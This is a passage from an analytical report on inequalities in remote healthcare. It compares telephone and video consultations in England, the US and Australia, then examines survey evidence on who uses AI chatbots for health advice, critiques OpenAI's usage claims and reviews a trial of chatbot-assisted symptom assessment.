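Patients who disliked portals and online booking could usually ignore them and ring the practice, but in the spring of 2020 many appointments themselves became remote. To keep people out of waiting rooms during the COVID-19 pandemic, GPs in England increased the remote share of consultations from under 30 per cent to about three quarters within weeks. Most remote consultations were telephone calls, with some by video, text or web form. Records from that period show what happens to different groups of patients when a health service makes remote appointments the norm.

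### England: more remote care in poorer areas

Aminu, Sinclair and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in the use of remote general practice consultations*, analysed the records of 19 million adults through OpenSAFELY, a secure platform that lets researchers run analyses of NHS records without handling them. The data came from practices that use one brand of record software, about 43 per cent of practices in England. The researchers calculated the share of appointments that staff had coded as remote over the three years from 23 March 2019.

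| Patients | 2019–20 | 2020–21 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 10.2% | 34.1% | 27.2% |
| Aged 18 to 49 | 10.6% | 37.8% | 30.8% |
| Aged 65 to 74 | 8.7% | 29.8% | 23.3% |
| Aged 85 and over | 14.7% | 35.4% | 27.5% |
| Women | 10.6% | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Men | 9.5% | 32.3% | 25.4% |
| Most deprived fifth | 10.6% | 34.7% | 27.8% |
| Least deprived fifth | 9.1% | 32.1% | 25.6% |
| White | 9.9% | 33.7% | 27.0% |
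| Black | 9.8% | 32.9% | 26.0% |
| Asian | 9.2% | 31.1% | 24.1% |

Before the pandemic the oldest patients had the highest share of remote appointments, possibly because relatives and care-home staff rang for them. Adults under 50 then overtook them. Aminu and colleagues suggest that younger adults more often consult about problems such as anxiety, which need no physical examination. Differences between ethnic groups were small, and White patients had the highest remote share once the researchers adjusted for age, sex and deprivation. But the software covers only about 19 per cent of London's population, so many minority patients are missing from the data.

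Patients in the most deprived areas had a slightly larger share of their appointments remotely in all three years, the opposite of the pattern for the NHS App. Aminu and colleagues report that this gradient had reversed by 2021–22, with the least deprived patients having 1.10 times the odds of a remote consultation. But in their own counts for that year, the least deprived still had 25.6 per cent of their appointments remotely, against 27.8 per cent for the most deprived. The 1.10 is probably a multiplier on the pre-pandemic odds ratio of 0.82, which would give 0.90, close to the 0.89 calculated from the raw counts. If so, the relative gap shrank but never reversed.

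These figures are shares of appointments that took place, so they leave out anyone who could not get through to the practice. The researchers also could not separate telephone from video appointments. A high remote share might mean that patients liked the convenience, or that the surgery had no room to see them in person.

*Consultation Rate and Mode by Deprivation in English General Practice*, by Vestesson, De Corte and colleagues, helps to tell these apart because it counts consultations per person. It covers 9.4 million consultations between March 2018 and February 2022, from a random sample of 600,000 patients at 397 practices. Its remote shares are higher than those from OpenSAFELY (41 per cent in the last year, against 27), partly because it also used booking information to work out how each consultation took place. The difference by deprivation runs in the same direction in both.

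In 2018–19, after adjusting for age and sex, people in the most deprived fifth of areas had 0.37 more face-to-face consultations a year than people in the least deprived fifth, and about the same number of remote consultations. By 2021–22, the face-to-face difference had fallen to 0.06. People in the most deprived areas now had more remote consultations, 1.91 a year against 1.78, but this offset less than half of the fall in the face-to-face difference. The overall difference in consultations halved, from 0.36 to 0.18 a year.

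Vestesson and colleagues treat this apparent move towards equality as a cause for concern, because the health of people in deprived areas worsened faster during the pandemic, so their need for care is unlikely to have fallen towards everyone else's. This is the disproportionate care law getting worse. They cite earlier work showing that practices in deprived areas handled 10 per cent more need than practices in affluent areas and received 7 per cent less funding, after adjustment. They also think staffing played a part. Staff in deprived practices were more likely to be older or from ethnic minorities, and so at higher risk from the virus, which may have kept more of them working from home. Some of the remote care in poor areas was therefore probably due to staffing and had little to do with what patients wanted.

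### The United States: similar totals, different channels

American surveys distinguish telephone from video appointments, and the two have very different users. *National Survey Trends in Telehealth Use in 2021* (Karimi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, which asked adults whether they had an appointment by telephone or video in the past four weeks. Between April and October 2021, 23.1 per cent of 670,155 adults said yes. From late July, the survey also asked whether the appointment was by telephone or video.

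The first two columns of figures below come from those later months. The last two multiply them to estimate the share of all adults who had a video or a telephone appointment. Medicaid is public insurance for people on low incomes.

| Adults | Any telehealth | Of these, by video | All adults: video | All adults: telephone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $25,000 | 24.3% | 48.7% | 12% | 12% |
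| Income over $100,000 | 18.7% | 68.8% | 13% | 6% |
| No high school diploma | 22.4% | 38.1% | 9% | 14% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 20.8% | 67.4% | 14% | 7% |
| Black | 24.7% | 53.6% | 13% | 11% |
| Latino | 21.8% | 50.7% | 11% | 11% |
| Asian | 20.2% | 51.3% | 10% | 10% |
| White | 19.0% | 61.9% | 12% | 7% |
| Medicaid | 26.3% | 54.5% | 14% | 12% |
| Private insurance | 18.6% | 65.9% | 12% | 6% |
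| Uninsured | 8.5% | 48.8% | 4% | 4% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 16.0% | 72.5% | 12% | 4% |
| Aged 65 and over | 22.0% | 43.5% | 10% | 12% |

Poorer adults were more likely to use telehealth overall, even after adjustment for age, race, education, insurance and region, when the lowest income group had 1.41 times the odds of the highest. Among people who used telehealth, however, the lowest income group had only 0.61 times the odds of having a video appointment, and people without a high school diploma had 0.50 times the odds of graduates.

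Researchers usually quote the share of remote appointments held by video, which makes the gap look wider than it is across the whole population. About the same proportion of poor and rich adults had a video appointment (12 and 13 per cent). The video shares differ mainly because poor adults also had twice as many telephone appointments. By the whole-population measure, Black adults and people on Medicaid were slightly more likely to have had a video appointment than White adults and the privately insured. But the survey did not adjust for need, which is greater among poorer people. The gap by education is clear on either measure.

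Uninsured people had hardly any telephone or video appointments. A call with a doctor still costs money, even though the telephone may be the simplest technology on offer.

Respondents filled in the survey online, and only between 1.3 and 10.3 per cent of the people approached took part. People without internet access are largely absent, so the survey probably understates how many relied on the telephone.

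Other American research finds less inequality. Three teams analysed the 2022 round of HINTS, the national health survey that also covers portals. Spaulding et al. (2024) found that attendance at telehealth visits did not differ by age, race, income or rural location. *Four in 10 adults choose telemedicine visits* (Solomon, 2024) reports an analysis of 5,437 adults who had seen a clinician, 43 per cent of them remotely. Older people, the uninsured and people without internet access were more likely to have had only telephone appointments, but income, race and education made no significant difference to whether people used telephone or video.

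The surveys' results differ partly because of sample size. HINTS had about 2,500 telehealth users, while the Household Pulse Survey had 143,462 in the analysis that followed up Karimi's, so HINTS could easily miss a modest gap. The results also depend on adjustment, as they did for portals, because a model that holds internet access constant leaves out any effect income has through broadband.

Some programmes also do not fully fit the pattern. Among 1.8 million people on Arizona's Medicaid, according to *Identifying Demographic Trends in the Use of Audio-Video and Audio-Only Telehealth*, Black patients were less likely to have video than telephone appointments, but older patients and Native Americans were more likely to have video.

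### Who decides between telephone and video?

A patient may have a telephone appointment because the practice has no video, the clinician offers only a call, or the patient prefers one. *Patient Characteristics Associated With Being Offered or Choosing Telephone vs Video* (2023) separates these reasons, using a national survey of people on Medicare, the public insurance for Americans over 65 and some disabled people. It covers 4,691 people whose practices offered telehealth. The odds in the table compare each group with its more advantaged counterpart, holding the other characteristics constant.

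| Step | Telephone only | Groups with higher odds of telephone only |
|---|---|---|
| What the practice offered | 23.3% | Income at or below the poverty line (1.89), Hispanic (1.41), aged 85 and over (1.62), low access to technology (2.05) |
| What the clinician offered, where the practice had both | 16.7% | Limited English (3.05), Hispanic (1.96), low access to technology (1.68) |
| What the patient had, after an offer of both | 43.1% | Aged 75 to 84 (2.68), moderate access to technology (2.65) |

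Poorer people tended to belong to practices that offered only a telephone service, which matches the pattern Tudor Hart found earlier with surgeries and equipment. *Updated National Survey Trends in Telehealth Utilization and Modality (2021-2022)* (2023), from ASPE, the US health department's policy research office, cites a study with a similar result. Clinicians in small practices in socially vulnerable communities were almost twice as likely to rely mainly on the telephone as those in less vulnerable ones.

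Language mattered when the clinician made the offer. Some clinicians may have judged correctly that a video call with an interpreter would be awkward, and others may have assumed that the patient could not manage it. Either way, the patient did not get to choose. The survey does not show how often each happened, and its estimate for limited English is imprecise, with a range from 1.28 to 7.31. In Australia, by contrast, people with limited English used video slightly more than proficient speakers did, so language difficulties need not lead patients to use the telephone.

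Age mattered mostly at the end, when patients could actually choose between telephone and video. Some preferred the telephone. Among people who already made video calls elsewhere and were offered both, 28.5 per cent still had a telephone appointment.

Devices and internet connections matter throughout. Earlier research cited in *Audio-Only Telehealth Use Among Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* (2024) found that 41 per cent of people on Medicare had no computer with high-speed internet. The third HINTS analysis, *Telehealth Use and Modality Choice Among US Adults* (Bolbocean, Hayes and Bogulski, 2026), found that 13.7 per cent of people who had only telephone appointments owned no smartphone or tablet, compared with 3.3 per cent of those who had video. Insurance mattered even more, with insured telehealth users 21 percentage points more likely to use video than uninsured ones.

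Bolbocean and colleagues also tried to rank the causes with a Shapley decomposition, which divides a model's explanatory power among groups of factors by averaging how much each group adds across every possible order of adding them. Devices, internet quality and use of online health tools accounted for 40.4 per cent of what the model could explain about who used video rather than telephone, and income, education and employment for 23.5 per cent. But the model explained only 8 per cent of the variation between people, so the digital factors explained about 3 per cent of it. Most of the variation comes from factors outside the model, possibly the practices and clinicians, whom HINTS did not survey.

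Privacy is harder to measure. Karimi and colleagues suggest that people on low incomes may take calls at work or have no private room at home. They also cite a poll of Americans aged 50 and over in which 20 per cent of people of colour and 6 per cent of White people were worried about privacy in telehealth. But privacy was a small part of the problem in one set of clinics. *An evaluation of telehealth services at New York City tuberculosis clinics* describes 730 planned video visits in 2021 and 2022, 92 of which, or about one in eight, became telephone calls. Physicians noted a reason for 55 of these calls, which was technical trouble in 42, the patient's request in 7, the patient's surroundings in 4 and translation in 2.

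### Did the gaps last?

ASPE tracked Household Pulse Survey data to August 2022 and found little change. Video made up 61.3 per cent of telehealth use among White adults and about 50 per cent among Black, Latino and Asian adults. People on Medicare were a partial exception, with no clear gap for Black or Latino patients after adjustment.

*National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020–2023* (Kim, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) covers telehealth as a whole, using a federal survey that interviews the same households several times over two years. The share of Americans with at least one telehealth visit rose from 7.2 per cent in 2020 to 12.1 per cent in 2021 and stayed there through 2023. Black, Hispanic and Asian people had about 17 to 23 per cent lower odds of using telehealth than White people. Poorer families and the uninsured also used it less. Among people who used telehealth, Black patients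 had 10 per cent more visits than White patients, which suggests that the difficulty was in getting started.

Kim's data and the Household Pulse Survey therefore show opposite income patterns. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so this is weak evidence that poorer Americans lost ground after 2021. Records from five hospitals in the University of Pennsylvania's health system, covering 46.1 million visits up to September 2024, add to the doubt. AJMC's *Telemedicine Use Remains Elevated but Access Gaps Persist After COVID-19* (2026) reports that people aged 65 and over had 0.47 times the odds of a remote visit that people under 40 had, and that Asian, Black and Hispanic patients also had lower odds than White patients. But lower-income patients used remote visits more, according to PH-KSP's *Telemedicine trends post Covid-19* (2026). People who used the hospital's portal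 had 1.44 times the odds of a remote visit, so patients who didn't use one digital service were also less likely to use the other.

Gaps by language and age seem more persistent than the gap by income. Qian, Zurl and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating the continuity of telehealth usage among Hispanics* that telehealth use fell faster among Hispanic people than among others between 2021 and 2023. In 2023, people who did not speak English had 0.77 times the odds of using telehealth that English speakers had.

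*Telemedicine Use Among Office-based Physicians in 2021 and 2024* (Myrick, Mahar and Ward, 2026) reports that the share of American office-based doctors using telemedicine fell from 86.5 per cent in 2021 to 80.0 per cent in 2024. The shift from telephone to video may matter more. In the health system for American military veterans, telephone visits had largely returned to pre-pandemic levels by 2023, while video had risen from almost nothing to settle at 11 to 12 per cent of outpatient care, according to *A New Equilibrium for Telemedicine*. If other providers follow, remote care will increasingly be by video, the channel that older and less educated patients use least.

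The opposite happened in Australia. *Uptake of video telehealth in general practice* (Butler, Law and colleagues, 2025) covers every GP consultation claimed from the national insurance scheme in 2022. Only 5.1 per cent of the 38 million telehealth consultations were by video, and the monthly share fell during the year, even after the government stopped paying for most long telephone calls. Disadvantaged patients used video slightly less, but this gap affected few people because hardly anyone, rich or poor, used video. Very ill patients used it more, and people with at least 20 GP consultations in the year were over three times as likely to have used it as people with one or two.

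### How far the telephone reached, and what a call is worth

Most remote GP care in England, and about 95 per cent in Australia, was by telephone. Americans as a whole used video more, but those aged 65 and over and those without a high school diploma had most of their telehealth by telephone. In 30 Californian health centre organisations that serve 1.3 million lower-income people a year, telephone appointments reached 67 per cent of primary care in April 2020, according to TechTarget's *Audio-only telehealth use on the decline among Medicare patients*. *Differences in Telemedicine Use for Patients With Diabetes* compares an academic health system with one that serves mainly poorer patients, and suggests that the second system's reliance on the telephone may have prevented gaps in access. *Examining the affordable connectivity program and telehealth use* surveyed a small number of lower-income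 Americans and found that video use varied by race, age and education, but telephone use did not vary significantly by any characteristic. A survey that small could have missed a real difference in telephone use.

AI health assistants do not necessarily have this advantage. A typed chatbot requires a suitable device, a connection and the confidence to describe a problem in writing, so it is more like a video appointment than a telephone call.

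Reaching more patients by telephone also does less good if a call gives them poorer care. Video lets a clinician see a rash, a wound or how someone is breathing, and sometimes the state of their home. ASPE cites studies in which patients were more satisfied with video than with the telephone, and in which people who used video had fewer emergency and hospital visits than those who did not. The second result is hard to interpret because video users tend to be younger and better off, and would probably have had fewer emergencies anyway. The study of diabetes patients cites research that found no preference between telephone and video. Vestesson and colleagues found little evidence on whether outcomes differ between remote and face-to-face care.

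How well a remote appointment works depends partly on the complaint. Aminu and colleagues cite evidence that remote consultations work for mental health problems, alcohol misuse, weight management and stopping smoking. They also cite evidence that clinicians communicate less well by telephone and miss things they would notice in person. People in deprived areas are more likely to have several long-term conditions, so they are more likely to need a physical examination.

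Whether a call helps a patient also depends on what they would have had otherwise. A worker who cannot take a morning off gains from a ten-minute call, even if a visit would have been better. In England, though, relative to the richest patients, the poorest lost face-to-face consultations faster than they gained remote ones, and some of them probably got a call in place of an examination they needed.

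## Who uses AI chatbots for health, and why?

By mid-2026 about a third of American adults were using AI chatbots for health. In surveys, better-off people are more likely to use them this way, even though chatbots, unlike portals and video appointments, do not depend on what a clinician or practice offers. Among users, poorer people are far more likely to have turned to a chatbot because they could not pay for a doctor.

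### How many people use them

Most estimates of how many American adults use chatbots for health lie between 20 and 34 per cent, and much of the difference comes from the wording of the question. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked adults what they used chatbots for, and one in five said medical advice (*Americans and AI 2026*, as reported in KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). Four months later, Pew's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) put the figure at 34 per cent. It listed eight reasons, such as understanding lab results or deciding whether to see a doctor, and counted anyone who gave at least one. Use was growing, but probably not by 14 points in four months. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a blood test may not think of it as medical advice, so the February question could have missed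 them.

Other organisations worded their questions differently. KFF, a health policy research organisation, asked in February and March about use in the past year (KFF, 2026), and in May it asked a new sample about monthly use (KFF, 2026). *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) reports a survey by the research organisation NORC on whether people had ever used AI for health information. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) describes a poll by Gallup and West Health, whose figure covers the past 30 days, according to the news agency AP (2026). EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* summarises a yearly survey by Rock Health, which invests in digital health companies.

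| Survey | Dates | Adults | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC (Burke-Garcia) | 9–13 October 2025 | 1,096 | Ever used AI for health information | 27% |
| Gallup (Raynes and Maese) | 27 October–22 December 2025 | Over 5,500 | Used AI for health information or advice in the past 30 days | 25% |
| Rock Health (EMARKETER) | December 2025 | About 8,000 | Has used a chatbot for health information | 32% |
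| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 | Ever uses chatbots for medical advice | 20% |
| KFF | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Used AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 | Uses AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever uses chatbots for any of eight health reasons | 34% |

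OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gives a much higher figure than any of the independent polls. In the company's own survey, three in five adults had used AI for their health or health care in the past three months.

Even the independent polls may slightly overestimate how many people use chatbots for health. In Pew's June survey, 3,362 of the 3,488 people answered online. Counting everyone who declined to join Pew's panel or later dropped out, the response rate was 3 per cent. Pew weights its results to match the population, but people who avoid the internet are the hardest to represent this way. Gaps in use by age and education could be somewhat wider than reported.

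### Income, race and insurance

Pew's June survey has the fullest breakdown.

| Adults | Use chatbots for health |
|---|---|
| Upper income | 48% |
| Middle income | 33% |
| Lower income | 28% |
| Four-year college degree | 44% |
| Some college | 34% |
| High school or less | 23% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 56% |
| Hispanic | 39% |
| Black | 35% |
| White | 29% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 44% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 40% |
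| Aged 50 to 64 | 32% |
| Aged 65 and over | 17% |

Upper-income adults are 1.7 times as likely as lower-income adults to use AI chatbots for health, a gap of 20 percentage points. In October 2025, NORC also found that younger, richer and more educated people were more likely to have tried AI for health. According to Pew, these patterns resemble those for chatbot use in general, so the gap may have more to do with who uses chatbots than with health itself.

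The education gap is narrower for chatbots than it was for patient portals. In 2022, portal use was 26 percentage points higher among American graduates than among everyone else. For chatbots the gap must be between 10 and 21 points, since non-graduates comprise two groups with usage rates of 34 and 23 per cent. Hispanic adults used portals less than others did, but they use chatbots for health more than White adults do.

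KFF's polls seem to contradict Pew's findings on income. In May 2026, about three in ten adults in every income and education group used AI for health at least monthly. In its summary of that poll, KFF describes AI use as more common among people with higher incomes or more education, so there is probably a small difference. Rock Health found no meaningful difference by income or education, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant.

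Pew and KFF probably disagree partly because they measured different frequencies of use. Pew counted anyone who ever uses a chatbot for health, while KFF in May counted people who do so every month. If many well-off people ask a chatbot about their health twice a year, while fewer poor people ask but do so often, Pew would find a wide income gap and KFF a narrow one. Pew's list of reasons may also favour people who already have a doctor, because only they can ask about a doctor's diagnosis or, in most cases, a lab result. This effect should be small, since the list also includes general reasons such as getting information quickly.

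Differences in how the two organisations reached people are a less likely cause. KFF held about 15 per cent of its May interviews by telephone, compared with 4 per cent for Pew, and drew a fifth of its sample from prepaid mobile numbers. That should have brought in more people who seldom go online and widened the income gap.

KFF's earlier poll, in February and March, is easier to reconcile with Pew because it compared people by insurance and race, finding no difference in the use of AI for physical health. Insurance is a poor stand-in for income, since many poor Americans have Medicaid. Uninsured people also tend to be young, and young people use chatbots most, so their age could raise their use while low income lowers it. The poll was too small to be decisive on race. Its margin of error was 8 points for a group of 234 people, so it could easily have missed a 10-point gap like the one Pew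 found between Hispanic and White adults. KFF's larger poll in May did find higher use among Hispanic adults.

Together, the surveys suggest that better-off Americans are more likely to have ever used a chatbot for health, but that regular use is fairly even between richer and poorer people. Poorer people are ill more often, so equal use still means less use relative to their need.

Mental health is the main exception. In KFF's February–March poll, 30 per cent of uninsured adults had asked AI about their mental health in the past year, compared with 14 per cent of insured adults. The figures were 21 per cent for Black adults, 19 per cent for Hispanic adults and 12 per cent for White adults. Age cannot fully explain the insurance gap, because uninsured adults had a higher rate than adults under 30 (28 per cent), the age group with the highest use. KFF does not publish the number of uninsured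 respondents, which may be small. Higher use could mean that chatbots reach these groups better or, equally, that these groups lack other care.

### Age

The widest gap is by age. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 17 per cent use chatbots for health, compared with 44 per cent of those under 30, although older people have far more illness. In February 2026, seven in ten older adults said they had heard at least a little about chatbots. Six per cent were very or extremely confident in using one, compared with 31 per cent of adults under 30.

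These surveys count only the person typing, so they understate how many older people benefit. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, *Nature Health*, April 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. About one in seven conversations about symptoms or a medical condition concerned someone else, such as a child, a partner or an ageing parent. The study does not separate conversations about parents from those about children, so the number of older people who get help this way is unknown. Those with a son or daughter who is comfortable with the technology are probably more likely to get it.

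Older people also see AI answers without opening a chatbot. In Pew's February survey, 38 per cent of those aged 65 and over read the AI summaries at the top of search results, compared with 72 per cent of adults under 30. The gap is proportionally larger for chatbots, which 23 per cent of the older group and 66 per cent of the younger group use for any purpose.

Older Americans may also need chatbots less than their illnesses suggest, because nearly all of them have Medicare. KFF found that 6 per cent of people aged 50 and over who had used AI for health gave the lack of a regular provider or appointment as a major reason, compared with 38 per cent of users under 30. An uninsured 25-year-old is usually healthier than a 75-year-old with heart failure and a cardiologist, but may have nobody to ask for medical advice.

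### Are the gaps narrowing?

Pew asked about chatbot use for any purpose in both 2024 and 2026.

| Age | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 55% | 66% |
| 30 to 49 | 41% | 61% |
| 50 to 64 | 25% | 42% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% |

People in their thirties and forties have nearly caught up with the youngest adults, cutting a 14-point gap to 5, but people aged 65 and over were 43 points behind the youngest in both 2024 and 2026. The youngest adults were 4.6 times as likely as the oldest to be users in 2024 and 2.9 times as likely in 2026. Over the same period, the oldest group went from 2.0 to 2.3 times as likely as the youngest to be non-users.

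The wording also changed. In 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026 it asked everyone whether they ever use one. Pew's two questions about health show how much such a change can matter. The gap between the youngest and oldest adults was 16 points for "medical advice" in February 2026 and 27 points for the eight reasons in June, but the ratio was about 2.5 both times. These figures don't show that older people fell behind in four months.

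In June 2024, KFF found that 17 per cent of adults, and 25 per cent of those under 30, asked a chatbot for health information at least monthly. By May 2026 the overall figure had reached 29 per cent. KFF's 2024 report gives no comparable figures by income, so its polls cannot show whether the income gap has changed.

NORC repeated its survey in 2026. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and over and first-time users. This fits the later phase of the inverse equity hypothesis, in which late starters begin to catch up. The gap in percentage points may not have narrowed, however, because "biggest" may refer to proportional growth. NORC also found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care, so distrust is unlikely to be what keeps them from using it.

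### Why people turn to a chatbot

Speed is the most common reason. In KFF's February–March poll, 65 per cent of people who had used AI for health said that wanting quick information or support was a major reason. Another 41 per cent wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, 36 per cent felt more comfortable asking in private, and 28 per cent had received test results before they could discuss them with a clinician. In Gallup's poll, 59 per cent of recent users had used AI for research before seeing a doctor and 56 per cent had done so afterwards, so for most people a chatbot supplements a clinician.

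Fewer people use AI for health because of cost or lack of access to care, but these reasons are more common among the poor. In Gallup's poll, 14 per cent of recent users had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit. The share was 32 per cent in households earning under $24,000 a year and 2 per cent in those earning $180,000 or more. KFF found that 32 per cent of AI health users with household incomes under $40,000 gave being unable to afford a provider as a major reason, and a quarter said the same about having no regular provider.

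These are shares of users, and fewer poor people are users. Combining Gallup's figures with Pew's gives a rough estimate for the whole population. If 28 per cent of lower-income adults use chatbots for health and 32 per cent of those users do so because they cannot afford care, that is about 9 per cent of all lower-income adults. For upper-income adults, 2 per cent of 48 per cent is about 1 per cent. The two surveys define income groups and chatbot use differently, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the gap is too large to be explained by those differences. Although lower-income adults are less likely to use chatbots for health, a much larger share of them do so because they cannot afford care.

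People also turn to AI for reasons other than cost. In Gallup's poll, 16 per cent of recent users had done so because they could not get access to a provider, and 21 per cent because a provider had made them feel dismissed or ignored. A free clinic might do little for people who feel that doctors do not listen.

For some poorer people, the alternative to a chatbot is probably social media. KFF found in May 2026 that 40 per cent of adults with incomes of $40,000 or less used social media for health information at least monthly, a larger share than used AI. Among uninsured social media users, 32 per cent said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not afford one. A chatbot may therefore do them some good even if it is much worse than a doctor.

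General information was the largest category of questions in the Copilot conversations, at 40.7 per cent, though many of these questions concerned specific drugs and diseases and may have had a personal motive. Questions about the user's own or a relative's symptoms made up 10.9 per cent, and questions about a condition or its treatment 8.0 per cent. Finding care and understanding insurance together accounted for nearly 6 per cent. People asking about getting care most often wanted to find a nearby clinic or specialist.

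About a fifth of the conversations were academic work or medical paperwork. Company totals for "health" use may therefore include many students and professionals, so they are a poor measure of how many patients a chatbot reaches. Costa-Gomes and colleagues had no data on users' income or insurance.

Symptoms and emotional troubles took up a larger share of the conversations in the evening and at night. OpenAI similarly reports that seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. But if clinics open only on weekdays, they are closed for 73 per cent of the week, so conversations spread evenly across the week would produce much the same figure. Since most people are asleep for part of those closed hours, conversations probably do lean somewhat towards evenings and weekends.

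### What they did next

In KFF's February–March poll, 58 per cent of people who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who had used it for mental health, 42 per cent followed up with a professional.

Young adults who asked AI about their physical health were less likely than users overall to see a doctor afterwards. KFF reports that 36 per cent of adults under 30 had asked, and 21 per cent of all adults under 30 had asked and then not seen a doctor. Nearly three in five young users therefore did not follow up, compared with about two in five of all users. Young users who asked about mental health were about as likely as others to go without follow-up, but so many had asked that 16 per cent of all adults under 30 had gone without it.

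Going without follow-up care is often harmless, as when someone asks about a cold that clears up or about running shoes. KFF does not report follow-up by income or insurance, so these figures cannot show whether the users who went without care were poor.

Gallup asked more directly whether people use chatbots in place of clinicians. Fourteen per cent of recent users said that AI information or advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese put this at 14 million adults, which does not fit their other figures. Recent users are a quarter of roughly 270 million adults, or about 67 million, and 14 per cent of that is a little over 9 million. Even the lower number is a lot of people skipping visits in a month. Some of those visits will have been needed and others not. Nineteen per cent of users said AI had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure.

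This question also leaves out the people the inverse care law describes. Someone who asked a chatbot because they could not afford a doctor had no visit to skip, so the 14 per cent does not include them, even though the chatbot was their only source of advice.

Rock Health reports that 81 per cent of users took some action after asking a chatbot. This figure is too broad to be useful because, according to HIT Consultant, "action" includes searching for more information, trying a new health behaviour and consulting a provider.

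Users are satisfied but cautious. In Pew's June survey, 47 per cent found the information extremely or very helpful and 48 per cent somewhat helpful. In Gallup's poll, only 4 per cent strongly trusted its accuracy, and 11 per cent said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. In May 2026 KFF found that graduates and people earning $90,000 or more were more likely to think they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true. Their confidence may be misplaced, but people who doubt their own judgement and have no doctor to check with are in a harder position.

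In KFF's February–March poll, 41 per cent of people who used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes. People without regular care are less likely to have such records.

### Messages from "hospital deserts"

OpenAI offers its own evidence that ChatGPT reaches places short of care. Over four weeks in late 2025, ChatGPT received an average of more than 580,000 health messages a week from Americans in "hospital deserts", which OpenAI defines as places more than a 30-minute drive from the nearest general or children's hospital.

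OpenAI gives neither the population of these places nor the number of health messages from the country as a whole. The weekly count would be evidence of heavier use only if the deserts' share of messages were larger than their share of people. If 3 per cent of Americans lived in deserts and sent 1 per cent of the messages, they would be using ChatGPT for health a third as much as the average American, and the weekly count could still run to hundreds of thousands.

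OpenAI's two rankings of the states do not agree. In the first, Wyoming has the largest share of all desert messages, at 4.15 per cent. In the second, by number of messages, Wyoming has 3,308 of about 555,000, or 0.6 per cent, while Oregon has 54,660. The percentages in the first ranking add up to only about 46, so they are more likely to be the share of each state's own health messages that came from its deserts. OpenAI labels the second ranking as covering a month, but its total is close to the weekly average.

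If that reading is right, and both rankings cover the same period, dividing the number of desert messages by the percentage gives each state's total health messages. Using census populations, that works out to about 14 messages per 100 residents in Wyoming, 15 in Montana and 19 in Mississippi, one of the poorest states. California had about 51 and New York about 63. These estimates rest on a guess about OpenAI's table, and states differ in their residents' ages and in which chatbots people prefer. Still, they suggest that, contrary to the company's argument, people in remote and poor states used ChatGPT for health much less than people in rich, urban ones.

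OpenAI has better evidence for its claim about need. It cites figures from the advisory firm Chartis showing that 46 per cent of rural hospitals lose money and more than 400 are vulnerable to closure. People in rural areas may well gain more from each conversation, but a message count cannot show that either.

### Outside the United States

The surveys above are all American, but most use is probably outside the United States. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health care every day. Only about 22 per cent of the Copilot conversations came from the United States, and about 45 per cent were in English.

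Neither company says who these users are. Costa-Gomes and colleagues leave comparing countries with strong and weak primary care to future research. High use in a poorer country could come from people in villages without a clinic or from graduates in the capital. The inverse equity hypothesis predicts that the graduates would start using chatbots first. Users also need to speak a language that the chatbot handles well.

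Some of the benefit may reach poorer countries through relatives abroad. OpenAI describes a tax professional in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost vision. The family blamed tiredness, but ChatGPT warned the daughter of a possible blood-pressure emergency and stroke. The mother checked her blood pressure and went to hospital, where she was treated, and she later recovered most of her sight. OpenAI chose this story to promote its product, so it doesn't show how often such warnings are right. The mother also had a way to measure her blood pressure, a hospital that could admit her and a daughter who knew what to ask.

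## Does the same assistant help everyone equally well?

The mother in Indonesia reached hospital partly because her daughter knew what to ask. Two people with the same illness can ask an assistant very different questions. Even if they give it the same facts, its answers may differ because of how they write or what they reveal about themselves. One of them may also have a better version, with a stronger model or a link to their medical records.

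### When members of the public do the asking

Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and colleagues ran the largest trial so far of whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Doctors wrote scenarios covering ten conditions, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Nearly 1,300 online participants each had to name the likely problem and choose a next step, such as seeing a GP or going to an emergency department, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

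The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use any other method, which for most people meant a search engine. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were among the strongest models at the time of the study in late 2024. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table gives the results from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

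| Who handled the scenario | Named the condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 95% | 56% |
| People using a chatbot | Under 35% | About 44% |
| People using other methods | Over 40% | No worse than chatbot users |

The models alone named the condition almost every time, but people using them did so only about a third of the time, less often than people using a search engine. Choosing the right next step matters more for safety, and the models did that only 56 per cent of the time, even when they had all the facts. People using the models scored 12 points lower. Better conversations would probably have closed that gap, but the remaining errors came from the models themselves.

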